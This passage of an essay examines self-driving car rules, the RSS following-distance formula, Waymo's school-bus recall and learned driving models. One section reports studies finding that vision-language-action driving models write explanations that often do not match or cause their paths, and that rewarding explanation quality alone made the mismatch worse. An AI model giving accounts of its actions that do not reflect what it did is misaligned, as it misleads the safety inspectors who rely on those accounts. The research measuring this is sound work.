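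Ranking the rules makes the choice between them explicit, so a regulator could inspect it, but somebody still has to make that choice. The company's production software had about 15 rules, and the paper estimates that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, any of which might conflict. Sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, as the paper suggests, makes this manageable. Human safety ranks first, but the order of the other groups is open for discussion, and the paper calls for public debate to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

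In another of their experiments, the car's manoeuvre depended on how the planner weighted different collisions. The planner received false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead. The car was moving at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it hit the other vehicle, because the longer path left more distance to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault counted as worse, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed.

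A strict ranking can also give odd results when a violation is slight. If keeping clearance outranks staying behind the line, a car one centimetre short of the required gap will cross the line to gain that centimetre. Designers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding up their weighted violations, but then they have to choose the weights.

A single ranking of rules probably doesn't suit every street either. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared a ranked rulebook with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios, and the two differed in about 20% of comparisons. Much of this probably reflects disagreement among people, since the typical annotator matched the majority only about 84% of the time. But rulebooks tailored to particular scenarios matched people's preferences better than a single general one. *DriveCombo* (2026), a test of how well AI models reason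 about traffic rules, uses one fixed order to decide the correct answer when rules conflict. Pedestrian safety comes first, then making way for emergency vehicles, then orders from people at the scene, then traffic lights, signs and road markings. This order is a sensible default, but it doesn't account for how badly the car would break each rule.

According to *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead may obey every rule until it reaches a position from which every path breaks one. A car can get into that position by pulling out to pass the van without checking that there is space in front of it. The paper's remedy is to predict such positions early, which helps only if the prediction is right.

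### Logics that allow exceptions

In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion. If "no car may cross a solid line" is true, a car still may not cross when a van appears to be parked in its lane. In defeasible logics, which belong to a family called non-monotonic, a rule holds unless something defeats it. The programmer can write that a solid line normally forbids crossing, that a parked vehicle and a clear road normally permit it, and that the permission defeats the prohibition. If the car then detects that the van is waiting at a red light, the permission is withdrawn and the prohibition applies again. Lawyers argue in a similar way. An engineer can also add an exception without rewriting the rule.

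*Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a car designed for Britain and adapted for the United States. It sorts legal rules into four levels by how binding they are, then looks for conflicting arguments. Turning at a red light could produce such a conflict, since Britain forbids it and most American states allow right turns after a stop.

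The logic draws conclusions from facts and priorities that people or other software must supply. One of the paper's sample rules requires drivers to give way to emergency vehicles "when safe to do so", and no rule of inference can determine what is safe. If the perception software wrongly reports the van as parked, the logic will derive the wrong permission even though its reasoning is valid.

### A formula for a safe gap

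Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to replace the word "safe" with mathematics. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known part is the minimum distance that a car should keep from the one in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

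The rear car's speed is vᵣ and the front car's is v_f. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

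In an illustrative case, two cars are both travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with a response time of half a second and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different distances.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 26 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s² | 17 m |
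| A wet road limits the rear car to 3 m/s² | 36 m |
| The front car stops dead, for example by hitting a wall | 40 m |

If a developer assumes that nobody brakes harder than 5 m/s², the driverless car can follow at 17 metres, but it will hit a car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s². If the developer assumes that any car might stop dead, the gap must be 40 metres, and in city traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. The formula replaces the vague word with a few numbers, which helps because regulators and companies can argue about them. But choosing the numbers still means judging how other people drive and how much risk is acceptable.

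*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) put the RSS model into a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, and proved that cars following the model do not collide in the lengthwise direction. The proof applies only to cars that behave as the model assumes. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the broader promise as zero accidents if all cars follow the rules, and notes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. Human drivers have not agreed to follow these rules, and RSS deals with them partly by assigning blame. A car that keeps its distance and is struck from behind is not at fault, but its passengers may still be hurt.

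RSS covers a narrow part of driving. It does not determine whether the van is parked, and a car could keep every required distance while driving past a school bus that is letting children off.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side. This rule is unusually clear, and Waymo's cars had software to obey it, but from September 2025 some of them stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing.

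Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why some of its cars set off while waiting for a school bus. The software had features to keep cars from impeding "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved to clear the road.

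Stopping for the bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible rules. They conflicted because the software relied on a prediction to decide whether the car was impeding the bus. A bus with its stop arm out is stopped on purpose, so a car that waits for it does not impede it. The conflict could appear without a change to either rule, so an engineer who reread both after the August release might have found nothing wrong.

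The first case Waymo knows of came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the bus's arm had folded back. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and it reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The fix gave staying still for the bus priority over getting out of the way, which, in the terms of Censi and colleagues, corrected the ranking of two rules.

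Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, and filed it on 10 December.

The explanation probably does not cover every incident. NHTSA had begun investigating in October because of an Atlanta case described in its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The car came out of a side street and turned left around the front of a stopped bus, close to students getting off. This is hard to interpret as making way for the bus. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six Atlanta cases since May,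 which suggests at least one came before the August release.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, which does not match the filing's account of cars that stopped and set off again. The fault Waymo described may well be real but only one of several.

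### After the fix

The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its general and special education buses, so its records are unusually good. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyer wrote to Waymo on 20 November that five violations had occurred since the company announced updates on 5 November. Those violations are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo was still rolling them out to its cars until 17 November.

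Later incidents are harder to excuse. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a school bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a school district representative quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that more violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total for the school year to 24.

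The January case had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A human agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Ranking the two rules correctly could not have prevented the car from driving on. The NTSB has since added a case from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

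The district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and Waymo refused. Koopman argues that the company should have treated school buses that were loading as outside its ODD until it could handle them. Waymo did something similar with floods in San Antonio a few months later. Excluding loading school buses would have meant losing about eight hours of service every school day, unless Waymo found a narrower way to avoid them, such as using the district's published stops and times.

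On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. The agency stated that most of the reported incidents in its investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which every affected car had the fix. Cars had kept passing school buses after the fix, and NHTSA wants to know why. The fix may still have helped, since the period after that date was much longer than the two months before it and the fleet had grown. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Those months include the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera or a police officer.

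### Are human drivers worse?

Waymo's main defence is that people also drive past school buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, claimed the November updates had made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses. In January he again rated the cars above human drivers and said they safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026).

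This point has some merit. Austin issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds in roughly the same period that Waymo received 24. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo wrote in its filing that its safety board had reviewed rates of improper passing by human drivers, but it gave no figures, and Peña's statements included none either.

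Critics have estimated how much more often Waymo's cars commit school-bus violations than human drivers do. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars, or 12%, with a rate of around 1% for human drivers. School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* assumes a fleet of only about 100 and puts Waymo's rate per vehicle at 65 times the average. Both comparisons are unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week and its fleet at about 2,000 cars, or 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times what an ordinary American car covers. Adjusting for mileage reduces the two ratios to about 3 and 16. These are still rough, since many vehicles in greater Austin never meet one of the district's buses, and Waymo's cars also drive at night, when no school buses are running.

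A fair comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers would divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped school buses. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered one. Until someone publishes such figures, claims that Waymo's cars do better or worse than people around school buses are unproven.

The Austin school police point out that about 98% of people who received a violation in the autumn term did not receive a second. On this view, people learn from a fine, while Waymo kept getting fined. The comparison is somewhat loose because Waymo's fleet drives as far in a week as about 150 Americans drive in a year, so even a very good fleet would get more than one ticket. But Waymo's violations after November came after the company had specifically tried to stop them, which suggests that a rule is hard to repair when several causes can break it.

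### Levy and Murnane's left turn

Waymo's cars now turn left across oncoming traffic every day with nobody at the wheel. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used that turn as an example of what computers could not do. They argued that computers are good at tasks that people can express as rules, and they doubted that anyone could find the rules for this one. Their view was reasonable at the time. That year, in a robot race across the Mojave Desert held by the Pentagon's research agency, the best vehicle covered less than 8 miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Six years later, Google revealed that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human control.

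The doubt was therefore wrong as a forecast. It rested on the ideas that a computer needs explicit rules to do a task and that nobody can write adequate rules for driving in traffic. The success of driverless cars counts against the first idea, since developers never found a complete set of rules for the left turn. They trained networks to detect other road users and predict their movements, and kept written rules for parts of the planning. They also made the task easier with detailed maps, restricted areas and remote staff.

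The claim that nobody can write adequate rules for traffic holds up fairly well. The stopped van supports it, and so does the Cruise car that misjudged an oncoming Prius during a left turn in 2022. But critics of driverless cars who rely on this claim should be careful, because it is easy to move from "nobody can write down how to do this" to "no machine will do it". Levy and Murnane made that inference, and it proved wrong within a few years.

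## Whether learning from data closes the gaps

Developers now train much of a driverless car's software on examples, which is the best objection to the premise that a machine's designed behaviour covers only what its makers anticipated. No engineer wrote a response to a cyclist carrying a ladder past a parked bus, but a trained car will probably slow down and leave more room, because the scene resembles thousands of others in its training data. The dispute is over whether training also prepares the car for scenes that resemble that data less, such as a flooded underpass or a pickup truck being towed backwards.

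### How a network learns to drive

Imitation learning trains a network to copy recorded human driving.

1. People drive cars that record camera images, speed and steering.
2. Software cuts the recordings into short examples. Each one pairs a few seconds of images with the path the driver took over the next five or six seconds.
3. The network receives the images and predicts a path, and a formula measures the average distance between this path and the driver's.
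4. An optimisation program adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce that distance, and repeats the process over millions of examples.

A network trained on recordings of human driving can learn to stop at stop signs without anyone defining a stop sign for it. If the recorded drivers stop at red octagons, predicting a stop there reduces the network's error. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University steered a van this way in the late 1980s with a small network called ALVINN.

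End-to-end driving applies such training to the whole task, from camera images to a path, in one network or in several that engineers train together. Training uses the error in the path to adjust every layer, including those that process the raw pixels, so the network can use details that nobody labelled. Uber's software lost Elaine Herzberg's tracking history whenever it changed her label, and a system without labels can't fail in quite that way. But engineers have no obvious place to insert a rule in such a system, and they find it harder to tell why the car did something.

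A network can also learn by driving in simulation, through a form of reinforcement learning. The network picks a path, the simulator moves the car along it and redraws the camera images from the new position, and the network picks again. A formula then scores the drive, deducting points for collisions and for leaving the road. The training program runs several attempts at the same scene and makes the choices in the above-average attempts more likely. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), this training improved the driving of a small model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, by 48.9% over the best version without it. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to carmakers, measured this itself.

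Engineers call such driving "closed-loop" because each action changes what happens next. In an open-loop test, the network only predicts paths for a recording, so it can do well and still drive badly. NVIDIA gives the example of a car that changes lanes. In the recording, the car in the next lane may carry on along its old path as if the lane change had not happened.

### How the gap returns

Driving data contains few examples of rare events for a system to copy. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult scenes. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them, roughly 2,000 miles. Those miles have to cover events as different as loose animals, fallen furniture and cyclists losing control, so any particular event may appear once or never.

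Ordinary training also gives such scenes little weight. Suppose a network's error in rare scenes is 20 times its usual error. If those scenes make up 0.03% of the data, they contribute only about 0.6% of the total error, so training can reduce the total more by improving performance in ordinary driving. Developers can repeat rare scenes more often during training, but only those they have collected.

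Simply recording more driving may help less than hoped. In NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the error in predicted paths fell from 1.016 metres to 0.880 when the training set grew from 100,000 video clips to 500,000, but only to 0.874 when it grew to two million. The experiment used a small model and a fixed amount of training, so a larger model might have gained more. In a separate comparison, a model 14 times the size had 11% less error. But these are averages over general driving and could hide larger changes in rare scenes.

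Small errors can also build up. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. If a network trained on these recordings lets the car drift, it has had little training in how to steer back, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong while the car is in a familiar position. If the car recovers from every error at once, the network makes an average of 0.1 wrong decisions in ten seconds. If the car instead never recovers from the first error, every later decision is wrong as well. The average then rises to about 4.9 wrong decisions in ten seconds and 19 in twenty, so doubling the time almost quadruples the errors. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total error in imitation learning can, at worst,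 grow with the square of the number of decisions.

Pomerleau had already encountered this problem and added altered images that showed the road as if the van were off-centre. Training in simulation is a more thorough remedy because the network practises recovering from its own mistakes, but the situations it can cover depend on the simulator. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in street scenes that software had reconstructed from real drives. It excluded from the results any event in which the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route, to limit the effect of flaws in the images, so the tests provide little evidence about large swerves.

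Recordings show what a driver did but not why, so a network may learn a cue that only accompanies the right action. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the light is visible in the training images, a network can predict braking from it and ignore the pedestrian the driver is braking for. The network will then do well on recordings, but on the road it can't use the light to decide when to brake, because the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

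The car's own recent motion can mislead in a similar way. Xu and colleagues cite studies of nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, in which software scored well by projecting the car's past movement forward without using the cameras. This shortcut is usually right because cars mostly keep moving as they were, but it fails when something in the street means the car must change speed or direction.

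Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, note that end-to-end systems can break traffic rules or collide even in scenarios they met during training. Their remedy adds a monitor that predicts about three seconds ahead. If it finds a likely collision, a missed stop signal or a car stuck in a dangerous place, a program of hand-written rules takes over the driving until the danger has passed. In the developers' simulator tests on three research systems, this prevented 64% of violations. The monitor is useful, but it covers only three hazards, all listed in advance. Combining learning with written rules can also cause new faults, as when a change in how Waymo's software predicted intentions led to a conflict with its rule for stopped school buses.

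### Driving models that write out their reasons

In the newest attempt to deal with rare events, developers take a model already trained on a vast range of text and images and train it further on driving. These vision-language-action models write a short explanation, such as "move left to clear the cones", before they output a path. Developers hope that the general training supplies what driving recordings lack. For example, very few recordings include an elephant on the road, but the model may have learned about elephants from material on the internet.

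Waymo's EMMA, a research model from 2024, builds on Google's Gemini and gives its answers for path planning, object detection and road understanding as text. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that its driving software includes a component trained with Gemini to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Waymo did not say in that account how well the component performs.

NVIDIA trained and tested Alpamayo-R1 using 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and added 700,000 clips with explanations that link a decision to something visible in the scene. The results below for two Alpamayo models all come from NVIDIA's own tests.

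| Model and test | Result | Did the model drive? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, difficult recorded scenes | Path error of 0.87 m, against 0.99 m without written reasons | No |
| Alpamayo-R1, 75 simulated scenes | Left the road in 11% (±2), against 17% (±3); close encounters in 3% (±2), against 4% (±3) | In simulation |
| Alpamayo-R1, city streets | No human intervention | Yes, over an unstated distance |
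| Alpamayo 2 Super, 1,434 difficult recorded samples | Path error of 0.91 m | No |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, 913 simulated scenes | Score of 1.50 (±0.13) | In simulation |

The path errors make the model look more accurate than it is, because the test counted only the closest of its six predictions for each scene, and a car can follow only one path. When NVIDIA measured the most likely path predicted by a small version of Alpamayo-R1 on another set of recordings, the error was about 1.9 metres even after reinforcement learning.

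In the simulated scenes, the reduction in cars leaving the road is fairly convincing. NVIDIA advertises a 25% reduction in close encounters, but this is a drop of one percentage point, or less than one scene in 75, which is well within the margin of error. The other road users also followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. If the score still means what it did in 2025, Alpamayo 2 Super drove about 1.5 kilometres between close encounters or departures from the road. Its test used different scenes from the earlier one, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

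A car would not necessarily run these large models. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes the original family as teachers from which carmakers can train smaller models. Alpamayo 2 Edge, with 2 billion internal numbers against the 34 billion of Alpamayo 2 Super, is small enough for a car's own computer. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 2 metres. To save computing power, it writes out reasons only when needed. It must therefore pick out the scenes that need reasoning, and it may not reason about a surprise that looks routine.

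### Whether the reasons steer the car

A written explanation would make a trained car easier to check, provided the car acts on it. NVIDIA found that it does not always do so. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the quality of the explanations, the grade a separate model gave them rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the car's path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for matching raised that share to 85%.

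NVIDIA has released its models and 1,727 hours of driving data, so outsiders can test the models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models on recorded scenes. They kept the camera images the same but edited the model's explanation, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They then measured how far the predicted path moved and subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, because any change to the text can shift the path slightly.

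In Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1, reversing the decision in the text moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. The text therefore has some influence on the path, but much less than the images. This is partly desirable, since a car should rely on camera images of a truck over a false sentence about it.

More worryingly, when Alpamayo 1.5 wrote in its unedited explanation that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. This may exaggerate the problem, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Another model, AutoVLA, produced paths that matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from a different set of recordings, but those paths barely responded to most changes in the meaning of its text. AutoVLA's explanation usually describes the path correctly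 but has little effect on it.

In a compatible result, *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations affect its actions, although the two often disagree. It also found that the explanations of another model, ORION, agree with its actions but don't cause them. A safety inspector therefore can't assume that a sensible explanation produced the manoeuvre it accompanies, or that a similar explanation will produce the next one.

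The explanations can depend on what is in the scene. When Manalu and colleagues erased an important object from the images, the new explanations no longer mentioned it, though the path did not always follow the revised text. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding of cause more directly. It asked 13 models which parts of a scene affected the car and what would change if, say, a green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing would score about 46% on that mix of questions, and four models did worse than chance.

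After training on driving, models did between 2 and 34 percentage points worse than the general-purpose models on which they were built. Some of this loss may reflect a weaker ability to answer questions in general. Still, the accuracy of a model's answers was not statistically related to the accuracy of its paths, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models drive better because they reason better.

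The explanations also cover a limited range of manoeuvres. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes. The model rarely or never wrote that it would pull over, move partly out of its lane, or abandon a sideways manoeuvre. A driver might need any of these to get round a stopped van or make way for a fire engine.

### Test sets of rare scenes

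Waymo turned the rare scenes from its logs into a public test for end-to-end models. The set has 4,021 clips of difficult situations, including flooded roads, debris, and emergency vehicles blocking the way. For each clip in the test, human raters found the moment when the car had to make a decision. They chose three possible paths and scored each out of 10 for qualities such as safety, legality and reaction time. A model's path gets the same score as a rated path if the two are close. The score falls steeply as the model's path moves further away, to a minimum of 4.

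Rating several paths is fairer than comparing a model with one driver, since there may be several good ways round a fallen scooter. But at normal city speeds, a path can be up to 1.8 metres to the side of the rated one five seconds ahead and still earn full marks. In a narrow street, a car that far off the rated path could hit a cyclist.

Outside teams submitted models, and Waymo scored them against ratings it had withheld. Three models that write out reasons scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99. Two that generate paths without language scored 7.72 and 7.78, and a much simpler network scored 7.54. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise found that language models' results varied more. The top model was trained with the test's scoring formula as its reward, so its lead may come as much from that as from its reasoning.

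Some evidence from these entries does favour language models. Xu and colleagues report that adding driving data from other sources clearly helped the language models but helped the path generators only slightly. They suggest that written reasoning lets a model apply general lessons across different cameras and cities. This is only a hypothesis, though worth testing, because there were few entries and they also differed in other ways.

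No model drove a car in this test, even in simulation. The set also contains rare events of kinds that Waymo knew to look for. Engineers wrote search criteria for most of the categories, and for one they used Gemini to find clips with particular unusual objects. A model can do well on these scenes and still fail on an event that nobody thought to search for.

### Scenes that never happened

Engineers can generate a scenario without a recording of the event. In February 2026 Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive worlds. Engineers can specify the car's actions, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe the weather in words, and the model generates matching camera images and lidar readings. Simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model can also turn a dashcam video into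 a simulation.

Waymo can then test or train its software in these scenes through closed-loop simulated driving. The examples show what Waymo can generate, but not whether its cars crash less as a result. NVIDIA offers a similar generator, OmniDreams, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*.

The realism of a simulation is difficult to check for exactly the events that matter most. Engineers can compare simulated rain with thousands of hours of recorded rain, but they have hardly any recordings of a car meeting an elephant. If the simulated elephant moves unrealistically, the car may learn the wrong response. Someone also still has to ask for a simulation of an unusual event, such as meeting an elephant or a pickup truck on tow.

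Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, try to automate the writing of edge-case scenarios for autonomous systems in general. One language model writes a scenario from a description of the system and its surroundings, a second criticises it, and a simulator runs the revised version. If the result is an edge case, the program creates similar scenarios. Otherwise it tries something new. Hodge and colleagues report that this finds more edge cases and hazards than simpler generators. Their scenarios arrange obstacles and destinations for a robot, so the result may not carry over to city traffic, but it suggests that engineers don't have to imagine every scenario themselves.

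### New events or the last surprise

Some developers expect larger models with broader training to handle events that nobody prepared them for. In January, NVIDIA claimed that its models "can think through novel or rare scenarios step by step". Whether this would amount to intuition is a separate question. Sceptics argue that each repair covers only the kind of event that prompted it. Waymo's recalls for the towed pickup and the flooded road both came after the event.

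A list of recalls makes the sceptics' case look stronger than it is, because companies report failures but nobody counts the strange events that a trained car handled well. Repairs can also apply beyond the original failure. When Uber changed its software to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere, the change applied to every street. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers can't foresee every situation for any automated car, whether they train it or write its rules. A failure in a new situation is therefore not, by itself, evidence against learning.

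But the developers' evidence is much weaker than their claim. The gains in NVIDIA's tests are modest, and the written reasons are only loosely connected to the driving. Training has clearly enabled cars to handle situations that engineers did not list, so the premise that designed behaviour covers only what the makers anticipated is too strong. However, nobody can yet predict which new situations a trained car will handle.

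A fair test would need kinds of events that are absent from the company's training data, tests and simulations. An independent body could collect such events, recreate them in a closed-loop simulator and count the failures of a fixed version of the software. After the company had trained a new version, the body would run both versions on a fresh collection of such events.

Suppose that the old version fails on 30% of 200 new kinds of event. The company trains on those 200, and the new version fails on only 3% of them. Both views predict that improvement, so it doesn't show which is right. The company then tests both versions on another 200 new kinds, and the old version again fails on about 30%. If the new version also fails on about 30%, the training helped only with the kinds it included. If the new version fails on 10%, it has learned something that carries over to other kinds. The sampling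 error on the 30% figure would be about three percentage points, so a drop from 30% to 10% would be hard to explain as luck.

The published tests don't isolate kinds of event that were absent from the training data. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on recordings from places it hadn't been trained on, and Waymo reserved some cities for its test set only. These tests measure how well a model handles new streets, but the events on a new street can be of kinds already in the training data. The hardest part of a better test would be agreeing on what counts as a new kind of event, and the company that trained the car probably shouldn't decide that.

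## What drivers' intuition is, and whether machines lack it

Human drivers also meet events that nobody taught them to handle. Critics of driverless cars argue that people handle them by intuition and that machines have no equivalent. Nobody can test that claim if intuition means whatever machines can't do yet.

A more useful definition is fast judgement from experience that the person cannot fully state as rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this unstated knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of faces, since almost anyone can pick out a friend in a crowd but few can explain how. Drivers have a lot of this tacit knowledge. They often sense that a car in the next lane is about to cut in, but when asked why, they may say only that it looked that way.

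Tacit knowledge doesn't separate people from machines, however, because engineers can't state the rules that a trained network follows either. A test of intuition has to measure whether the judgement is quick and correct. Britain has tested learner drivers in roughly this way since 2002. They watch 14 video clips and click when they see a hazard developing, such as a van about to pull out. They score up to five points for a prompt click and don't have to explain it.

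### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something the expert has stored in memory, and this provides the answer.

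On their account, such intuition is reliable only when the surroundings are regular enough for cues to predict what happens next, and the person has practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters largely meet these conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast distant political events don't. Confidence is a poor guide, since people without the skill can feel just as sure.

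Much ordinary driving meets both conditions. In a later book, Kahneman gave the example of taking a bend, where a driver who brakes too late feels the mistake at once. Drivers get much worse feedback about danger. Suppose a driver often overtakes on a blind bend, with a 1 in 200 chance of meeting an oncoming car each time. There is a 61% chance that the first 100 attempts all go well, so the driver will probably conclude from experience that the manoeuvre is safe.

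### Four abilities to look for

Brenden Lake and colleagues, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), argued that people learn from few examples because they begin with basic knowledge of the world. This knowledge includes intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects still exist when out of sight and do not pass through each other. Infants show signs of this within a few months of birth. It also includes intuitive psychology, the expectation that people act to reach goals. Lake and colleagues thought both would help a driverless car most where training data is scarce, for example in an unusual construction zone.

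In traffic, this knowledge supports at least four abilities:

- filling in what is hidden, as when two feet visible under a parked van imply a person behind it;
- remembering what has gone out of sight, such as a cyclist behind a bus or a police officer whom cross-traffic hides for a moment;
- reading purpose, for instance that a man jogging beside the road with his arm raised wants to catch the bus;
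- noticing that something is odd, such as every car ahead swinging wide of an apparently empty patch of road.

A machine might have some of these and lack others.

### Cummings's ladder

Cummings bases her case against machine intuition on four levels of behaviour, which she developed from a scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. She illustrates each level with a driving task.

| Level | Driving task | What the driver needs |
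|---|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping between the lane lines | Movements that practice has made automatic |
| Rule | Stopping at a stop sign | The right stored procedure for the place and time |
| Knowledge | Recognising a stop sign half covered by leaves | A mental model that supplies the missing part |
| Expertise | Choosing a way when several signs conflict | Judgement and intuition |

She argues that uncertainty rises with each level. At the lowest level the driver has nearly all the information the task requires, while at the highest there may be many unknowns and no clear rule. Coping with uncertainty takes top-down reasoning, which uses expectation and experience to fill gaps in what the driver senses. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensor readings alone. In her view, machine learning reasons only from the bottom up, so it can perform skills well when the sensors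 are reliable but can't handle the upper levels without substantial human oversight.

The ladder is a helpful way to sort driving tasks, though uncertainty does not follow it as neatly as she suggests. Recovering from a skid on black ice, for example, is a skill, but it involves a lot of uncertainty. Her weakest premise is about machine learning. To support it, she wrote in 2021 that algorithms had been unable to recognise illusions such as the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three notched discs and three V shapes in which most people see two overlapping triangles. But in 2020 William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox had reported that a network trained only to predict the next frame of a video responded somewhat as neurons in the brain do to the missing edges of a square suggested by four notched discs.

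Driverless cars also use expectations all the time. A detailed map gives a car the expectation of a stop sign at a junction even if leaves cover the sign completely. In 2023, Cruise and Waymo cars hit a bus and a towed pickup, respectively, because of wrong expectations about where the bus ended and where the pickup would go. The cars had a kind of top-down reasoning, so a better criticism is that they kept relying on an expectation after the evidence contradicted it.

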